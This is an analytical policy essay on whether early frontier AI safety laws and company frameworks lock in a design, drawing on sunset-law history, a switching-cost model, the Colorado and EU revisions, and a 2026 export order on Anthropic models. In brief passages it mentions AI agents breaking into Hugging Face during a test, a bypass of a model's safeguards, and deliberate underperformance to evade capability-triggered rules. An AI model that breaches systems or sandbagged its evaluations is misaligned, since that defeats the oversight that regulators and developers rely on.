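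Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2027 could be matched with 8 × 10^25 in 2028 and 4 × 10^25 in 2029. At the next review, the Under Secretary could see that equally dangerous models were no longer covered by the law, but could only ask Congress to amend it. The bill also does not specify whether a later Under Secretary could reverse an increase that turned out to be a mistake.

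One defence of the one-way power is that legislators are often reluctant to let an official bring new companies under a law, and that small developers benefit from knowing the threshold will not be lowered to cover them without a vote. But Congress could have met that concern with a limited power to lower the thresholds, subject to a long notice period or a congressional veto. The June draft at least required yearly recommendations on the definitions, which could have proposed widening or narrowing them, and a list of gaps in CAISI's legal powers. The July bill drops both duties.

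### How sunset laws have worked

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, setting dates on which state agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. About three dozen states had such laws by the early 1980s. Legislators found the reviews slow and expensive, and roughly a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws by the early 1990s. The agencies that closed were mostly minor, such as small licensing boards. Legislatures nearly always renewed important agencies, although they often changed them in the process.

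Those changes support the case for sunset clauses. A legislature that has to renew an agency has to discuss it, and may fix problems that nobody would otherwise have found time for. There is less evidence that expiry removes rules that have outlived their purpose, at least when the rules have defenders.

Legislators can also use a law's expiry date as leverage on unrelated bills. Texas kept its sunset law, and in 2017 its legislators ended their regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, had used the approaching deadline to force a special session on unrelated bills. The board survived. A frontier AI law due to expire would give the same leverage to anyone able to delay its renewal, whether or not they cared about AI.

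Congress also has a mixed record with sunset clauses. The Patriot Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, partly because legislators had written them in a hurry after the September 11 attacks. After a short extension, Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006. It gave the other two new expiry dates, and they lapsed in March 2020.

The June AI draft included an example of how an expiry date can interrupt a useful law. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one of the draft's cybersecurity provisions would have extended the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which helps companies share information about threats without antitrust worries. Few legislators had objected to the act's protections, but Congress let them lapse at the end of September 2025 during a federal budget dispute and revived them temporarily about six weeks later.

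In 2007, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended temporary legislation as a reasonable response to problems that legislators do not yet understand. They can act, watch the results and then decide again with better information. The drawback is that supporters must assemble a majority twice. His argument fits frontier AI fairly well, since nobody yet knows how well the framework laws work, but it depends on a trial period long enough to produce some results, a condition the June draft barely met.

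Legislatures can also revise a law that has no expiry date. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center said that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original law was therefore not locked in, but the people who pushed hardest for revision wanted less regulation, and a clause that makes a law easier to reopen helps whichever side is better organised when that happens.

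### Planned adaptation

In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied a more demanding approach, which they called planned adaptation. Under this approach, a government commits in advance to reconsidering a rule and works to produce the evidence it will need for the review. They found only a handful of examples in US environmental, health and safety regulation. Reviews without a plan for gathering evidence were easier to find.

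Their best-known example is the US standard for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years in light of current science. The reviews draw on government-funded research into how particles affect health, and outside scientists advise on the results. The agency first set a particle standard in 1971. It has since tightened the standard several times and switched from measuring all airborne dust to measuring the much finer particles that do more harm. AI regulators would need to make a similar switch if training compute stopped being a useful measure.

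The reviews have often been late. The first revision of the particle standard came in 1987, and the next followed in 1997 only after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. A review clause for AI would probably also need a way for someone outside the agency to force a review, such as a right to sue over a missed one or a fixed date like the one Congress set for the new reactor licensing rule, Part 53.

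The AI texts contain parts of such a system. The June draft came closest, because it combined incident reports, verifiers' findings, an authorised budget of $100 million a year for CAISI and a duty to turn the evidence into yearly recommendations. The July bill keeps the incident reports and the verification, and the Under Secretary's yearly review could use both. California will have incident reports and a yearly review, but the review does not cover most of the questions that the 2026 incidents raised.

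### Whether to act now or wait

If revision is difficult, legislators may be tempted to wait for a better design. A simple calculation shows when that makes sense.

Suppose a first design would provide protection worth v a year. After t years, a better design, worth w a year, becomes available with probability p. If it does not, legislators who waited adopt the first design at that point. Legislators value the protection provided over a total of T years, and replacing a law already in force subtracts k from that value.

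Acting now gains vt, the protection the public would otherwise go without during the first t years. The possible loss comes later. If the better design appears, it is worth an extra (w − v)(T − t) over the remaining years. Legislators who acted early can pay k to switch, or keep the old design and forgo the extra value, and they will choose whichever loses less. Acting now is therefore better if:

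vt > p × the smaller of k and (w − v)(T − t)

If v = 1, w = 2, t = 3, T = 10 and p = 0.5, early action gains 3, and the better design would be worth an extra 7.

| | Switching cost 4 | Switching cost 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 + 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 11.5 | 10, since switching is not worthwhile |
| Wait | 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5 | 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5 |
| Better choice | Act | Wait |

Waiting becomes the better choice when the switching cost exceeds 6. But if the chance of a better design is below 3 in 7, or about 43 percent, legislators should act now whatever the switching cost, because acting is worth the risk of losing the better design's whole benefit. The case for waiting therefore assumes that a better design is fairly likely, that it will arrive soon, and that the first law would have a high switching cost.

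A revision clause helps by lowering the switching cost, k. If it cut k from 8 to 4, acting now would become the better choice. But the clause only helps if it covers the change legislators later want to make. The federal bill's power to raise thresholds makes it easier to exempt developers, but doesn't help if the law needs to cover more of them.

An expiry clause also risks leaving no law in place. In the example, suppose a three-year expiry reduces the switching cost from 8 to 4, but with probability q Congress deadlocks and leaves no law for the remaining seven years. Acting would then yield 11.5 without a deadlock and 3 with one, or 11.5 − 8.5q on average. That is better than a permanent law, worth 10, only if q is below about 18 percent, and better than waiting, worth 10.5, only if q is below about 12 percent. These conditions are demanding because Congress often misses its own deadlines.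 They would be less demanding if state laws came back into force when the law expired.

The timing of a review also matters if the switching cost grows as auditors, lawyers and compliance staff adapt to the existing framework. Suppose the cost is 4 in year three and rises by 1 each year after that. In year four the better design has six years left to run, so switching gains 6 and costs 5. In year five it gains 5 and costs 6. A review every four years would therefore come while switching is still worthwhile, but a review every five years would come too late.

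### What the calculation leaves out

The model's most important omission is learning from enforcement. It assumes the better design is equally likely to appear whether or not legislators act, but a law in force produces incident reports, audits and court cases that show what is wrong with it. If acting raised the chance of finding a better design from 50 to 80 percent, early action at a switching cost of 4 would be worth 12.4 instead of 11.5. At a switching cost of 8, it would still be worth only 10, because the switching cost would keep legislators from adopting the better design even if they found it.

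The model also spreads the benefits evenly over the years. A frontier AI law exists mainly to prevent rare disasters, and a disaster during the waiting period could outweigh everything gained from a better design later. But if the most dangerous systems are several years away, the early years of protection are worth less than in the model.

Three state laws already exist, so v for a federal bill is only the protection it adds to theirs. If the federal law displaced stronger state duties, v could be negative in those states, in which case waiting would be better at any switching cost.

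Finally, k stands for the cost to society, but the people who decide respond to the costs they bear themselves. A change that costs society 2 and gains it 7 may still fail if most of that cost falls on a few companies with good lobbyists. A mandatory review cannot remove that obstacle, but a published official finding that the old design no longer works would make it harder for legislators to say they did not know.

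## Whether options have already narrowed and whether the fear is overstated

The fear of lock-in rests on four premises: the 2023–2024 design has flaws, laws copy it, copying makes it hard to revise, and governments and developers would otherwise adopt something better. Events from 2024 to 2026 support the claims about flaws and copying fairly well, but give much weaker support to the claim that revision is hard. The claim that something better would otherwise be adopted depends largely on why some stricter proposals failed.

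### Flaws and copying

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the stage at which the laws' main public duty applies, so the design had at least one serious gap. The importance of such gaps is harder to judge, because nobody has estimated how much harm a different design would have prevented.

The evidence of copying is also good, though CSIS calls the process "coevolution". It argues that overlapping groups worked on several of the texts at once between autumn 2023 and 2025. State legislators coordinated, and some of the groups active in both Europe and the United States shared philanthropic funders. CSIS also cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers that found a great deal of agreement between company frameworks and the European code.

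On this account, legislators had no finished original to copy. That makes little difference to lock-in, because a design can be hard to abandon regardless of how it spread. CSIS also describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator" that the parties would agree to. Such a compromise may be hard to strengthen, because a stricter version could lose some of the support that got it passed.

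### Two AI laws that legislators revised before they applied

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, aimed to stop "high-risk" AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Companies would have owed a duty of care, and those using the systems would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and set up a working group to propose changes. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session and in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

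Colorado's AI law then changed very quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. The state's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to delay enforcement. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) dates the court order blocking enforcement to 27 April, the introduction of a replacement bill to 1 May, and Governor Polis's signature to 14 May.

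Colorado's new law mainly requires companies to give notice. They must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. People can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

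The revision went from introduction to signature in thirteen days, but that is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. Its supporters had been trying for two years, and the original duties never took effect, so auditors and compliance staff had little chance to become defenders of the law.

The EU also acted just before a deadline. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, records the Council's final approval in June 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. They delayed those duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They also delayed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, from August 2027 to August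 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the package the first substantive amendment to the Act.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay was partly meant to give businesses time to apply technical standards, many of which were still unfinished. The lack of finished standards probably made the delay easier to accept, because a company that has already paid to meet a standard has less to gain from a postponement and may resent rivals who get more time.

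Neither revision changed the 2023–2024 design. Colorado's law concerned decisions about individuals, and the EU delayed only its high-risk chapter, not its separate duties for general-purpose models. The EU amendments even gave more power to the AI Office, which supervises the developers of those models.

Both revisions also reduced or delayed duties, which many of the regulated companies wanted. Lock-in theory predicts resistance from those who would lose from a change, but these companies stood to gain. A better test would be whether a legislature would strengthen or redesign a frontier law already in force, over the objections of companies that had paid to comply with it. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. New York has already rewritten its frontier law once, but that brought it closer to California's.

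### The export-control order of June 2026

Federal officials have also restricted AI models without using a safety-framework law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying technology, but Anthropic designed Fable for the general public and Mythos, which had fewer restrictions, for specialised users.

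The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

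In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) traces the warning to an Amazon researcher and says Amazon's chief executive passed it to officials. He also explains why the order's legal basis is uncertain. Export controls usually apply to goods, software or technical information that crosses a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, they can also apply when a foreigner inside the country gains access to controlled technology. But Fable 5 customers never receive the model itself, which stays on American servers, and Reddie considers it unsettled whether the existing rules cover access alone.

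A letter of 26 June let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the episode as the first major use of US export-control law directly against AI models rather than chips. Under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's terms, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on standards for releasing future models. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

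The order did not depend on whether Fable 5 had crossed a capability threshold or whether Anthropic had followed its framework. It came after release, although Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute beforehand. The early frameworks therefore did not stop the government from restricting a model on its own judgment.

The order was a crude alternative, however, with no published criteria. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments but wants the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts. It objected that the order met none of these conditions.

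The episode could also make private negotiation before major releases a habit. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after its own discussions with the government, and ARI calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". If developers come to expect these negotiations and officials come to value the influence they gain, both may resist a public rule that replaces them.

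### What disappeared after SB 1047

If the early design displaced better alternatives, there should be proposals that had a realistic chance of passing until frameworks gave legislators an easier option. The most obvious candidates are the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care and government licensing.

#### The shutdown requirement

SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a covered model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to the bill text quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement.

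Company safety frameworks probably did not displace a mandatory shutdown power. SB 1047 required a written safety framework as well, so its drafters evidently thought developers should have both. EU legislators never considered a shutdown power, even though almost no company frameworks existed to offer as a substitute when they reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

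The idea has not vanished completely either. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a federal kill-switch bill in November 2026, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model's development or use in an emergency.

#### The duty of reasonable care

SB 1047 would also have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The bill was already a compromise. Communications of the ACM reports that Anthropic endorsed it only after legislators had replaced a stricter standard of care and removed a criminal penalty.

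Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest models and, according to Michigan Public (2024), to the burden it could place on California's leading AI companies. He wanted future legislation to concentrate on AI that operates in high-risk settings and makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, Fortune (2024) reported.

A year later he signed SB 53, which addresses neither of these objections to the bill's scope. Its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and it does not focus on high-risk settings. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to propose a response if smaller developers created a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision.

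The scope of SB 1047 was probably not the decisive problem. The newsletter thezvi argued at the time that Newsom, under heavy lobbying, had based his decision on his own political prospects. Removing the shutdown and care duties may have done more to change his mind, though by then he also had a report from his own expert group.

New York offers better evidence of displacement. In June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law, its legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which it later dropped. Governor Hochul might have insisted on removing the ban even without SB 53, but that law gave her a ready-made alternative that a large state had already accepted.

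#### Licensing

OpenAI supported licensing powerful models in 2023, CSIS notes, but none of the three state laws requires developers to obtain a licence. The timing is consistent with company frameworks having displaced licensing, since the first ones appeared that same year and gave governments a milder option. But political support for regulation also fell sharply when President Trump took office, and his administration would probably have opposed a licensing law even without the frameworks.

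The effects of frameworks and politics are easier to separate in principle than with the evidence now available:

| Proposal | Evidence that would suggest displacement | Evidence that would suggest politics | Best judgment so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown requirement | Drafters removed it because they thought frameworks already covered emergencies | It also failed where nobody was proposing frameworks | Mostly politics |
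| Reasonable care | New York officials accepted the ban until SB 53 offered a substitute | They opposed the ban before SB 53 was final | Politics in California, possible displacement in New York |
| Licensing | Papers from 2023 show companies or officials offering frameworks instead | Support remained until the change of administration | Unclear |

Negotiating drafts, lobbying records and interviews with legislative staff could provide much of this evidence. It cannot come from counting the provisions in final laws, because those laws don't show why a proposal was rejected.

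Even if displacement occurred, the displaced alternative was not necessarily better. Officials could have changed SB 1047's compute threshold starting in 2027, but they could not have lowered its other threshold, a training cost of $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell by a constant percentage each year, it would have dropped below $100 million after about 16 months. A model just above the compute threshold would then have been exempt, so SB 1047 also had a serious revision problem.

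### The case that the fear is overstated

One sceptical argument is that the laws contain too little to lock in. SB 53 requires a framework but lets each developer choose its tests, thresholds and safeguards. *A Moving Target*, by the policy researcher Leicht, argues that transparency rules, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations can work whatever technical approach AI takes next.

The history of American steamboats suggests that vague laws have drawbacks too. In April 1838 the boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. *Boiler Wrecks* recounts that Congress passed a safety law that July, which required inspectors to check that hulls were sound and boilers safe but did not define "safe". Boats also had to carry "suitable" lifeboats. In 1852 the Henry Clay, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing another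 boat, and at least 70 people died. *Boiler Wrecks* infers that an inspector had approved the Henry Clay.

The 1838 steamboat law left safety standards mostly to inspectors, who had different ideas of safety, and owners, who wanted faster boats. An AI law with few specific requirements similarly lets developers improve their practices without asking a legislature, but it doesn't require them to improve.

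Sceptics can also argue that a first law builds the capacity to write a second. The steamboat laws partly support this, because the weak first law did not prevent stronger ones. The 1852 law kept the earlier inspections and added boiler pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service, whose duties the Coast Guard later inherited.

But the national service came 33 years after the first law, and the 1838 law did little to build expertise. Federal district judges chose the inspectors, although most judges knew little about boilers. Many people who understood boilers were disqualified because they had a financial interest in making steamboats. AI auditing has a similar shortage of independent experts.

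Capacity may be easier to build through government institutes than through binding rules. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that early attempts at binding rules used up political goodwill and united opponents who would be better organised next time. He thinks government AI safety institutes gained expertise and credibility with much less resistance. Later events partly support him. The US institute lost "safety" from its name, but as CAISI it now has testing agreements with five leading developers.

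A third argument is that crises reopen questions that seemed settled, and a design that looks permanent may have few defenders after an accident. Congress passed the 1852 law 33 days after the Henry Clay disaster. In 2026 an administration that had opposed AI regulation briefly considered requiring government review of new models because of what one model, Mythos, could do.

Relying on crises means accepting the harm they cause, and the laws that follow tend to target the latest accident. The 1852 steamboat law regulated boilers and safety equipment in detail but did not ban racing. In 1865 the Sultana set off with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it could safely carry. The boiler exploded, killing more than 1,700 people. Congress took nearly six more years to create the national inspection service and let inspectors limit passenger numbers. After an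 AI disaster, legislators might similarly add another compulsory test without asking whether testing single models was the right approach.

A different objection, based on ARI's complaint that developers are retreating from their commitments, is that the rules are too easy to weaken. If that is the main danger, the public needs rules that are harder to change, and lock-in could even be useful.

Erosion and lock-in can happen together, though. A statute can require a framework for decades while developers gradually remove its demanding commitments. Developers could then comply easily, but the requirement would be hard to repeal because it would still look like protection. Legislators could guard against both problems by fixing a minimum level of safety while leaving the methods open to revision.

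### Waiting, or preserving options

Leicht doubts that anyone knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He wrote *A Moving Target* in July 2025, just after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. In his account, the EU first drafted its AI Act to regulate particular uses of AI, then had to add rules for general-purpose models when those became important. The growing use of inference compute then made thresholds based on training compute less useful. He worries that premature rules could "calcify misguided barriers".

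He considers two ways to legislate under this uncertainty. Rules that work for any kind of AI, such as transparency duties, are worthwhile but too modest for the largest risks. Conditional rules, which apply only once AI passes some test or economic measure, could be more ambitious. But companies can't be sure when a vague condition covers them, and they can manipulate a precise one, perhaps by making a model perform badly on purpose. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect until later.

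Leicht's criticism of conditional rules also applies to safety frameworks, since a capability threshold is a promise to act if a test gives a certain result. His criticism therefore supports the claim that the early design has flaws, though he is sceptical of replacing it with something more comprehensive.

He largely concedes one weakness in his case for waiting, which is that a change in how AI works may become obvious only after it has had large effects, when it may be too late to prepare. The trend he described in 2025, towards agents that carry out long tasks on their own, has also continued. This correct forecast suggests that legislators sometimes have longer to respond than his history of the EU Act implies, although one correct forecast does not make the next change predictable.

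Leicht's disagreement with existing law is also limited. He opposed the moratorium and supports transparency rules, so he is mainly warning against a much larger law.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate instead of regulating heavily or doing nothing. Governments would build expert agencies, collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models and use legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock expect this to cost taxpayers some money but burden AI companies very little. If a serious danger became clear, governments could respond without first creating the necessary institutions.

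Existing laws do some of this. SB 53 requires reports and protects whistleblowers, but California's legislature has to approve any change to its definitions. New York's law lets an office write regulations, but legislators removed the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier version. CSIS calls that a missed opportunity.

However, preparation favors some regulatory designs over others. An agency that spends five years reading developers' frameworks and testing individual models will become good at those jobs, but it may learn little about inspecting a company's research operations or tracking the combined effects of many small models. To keep other designs available, governments would have to pay for skills that current law does not require.

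Governments would also need to decide when to use their new capacity. Winter and Bullock favor regulating once the need becomes clear, but developers, officials and the public may disagree about when that is. Better information should narrow the disagreement, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Wording, institutions and the first draft

"Lock-in" could refer to the wording of the rules, the institutions that apply them, or the assumption that developers write the first draft. These could last for different reasons and for different lengths of time.

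Legislators in several places have used the same compute threshold and the same floor of 50 casualties, which is strong evidence that wording spreads. But the evidence that legislators can't change that wording later is weak. New York replaced much of its own text before the law took effect, and Colorado's legislature acted fast when its leaders and the affected companies wanted the same thing. Federal preemption could stop states from strengthening their wording, but Congress has not enacted it.

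There is even less evidence that institutions are locked in, mainly because most of them are new. ARI points out that a private market for independent assessment does not yet exist, and compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028. The histories of credit ratings and nuclear licensing give good reason to expect such institutions to become harder to replace over time, but that is still a forecast. Legislators could still choose a different system before many people depend on this one.

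The assumption that developers write the first draft has the most evidence. The three state laws, the European code and the federal bill all have developers write their own frameworks, which governments then check or constrain to varying degrees. Developers also help draft the laws. Anthropic's 2025 proposal was an early example, and by August 2026 each of the three leading developers had published a blueprint for federal legislation. Even the export-control dispute, which began with a government order, ended with Anthropic agreeing to help write standards for future releases.

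This practice is not locked in merely because it has persisted. Developers know their models best, so governments might have asked them to go first even if the early frameworks had never existed. Chinese regulators wrote rules without waiting for company frameworks, which shows that governments can go first, but those rules were not designed for catastrophic risks.

The FRONTIER Act bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could provide a test of lock-in. If the Under Secretary began with the dangers, set thresholds for them and then asked developers to comment, that would show that the usual order can be reversed. If the Under Secretary had the staff and authority to do that but instead issued a summary of what company frameworks already contained, that would be much better evidence of lock-in than the similarities between today's statutes.
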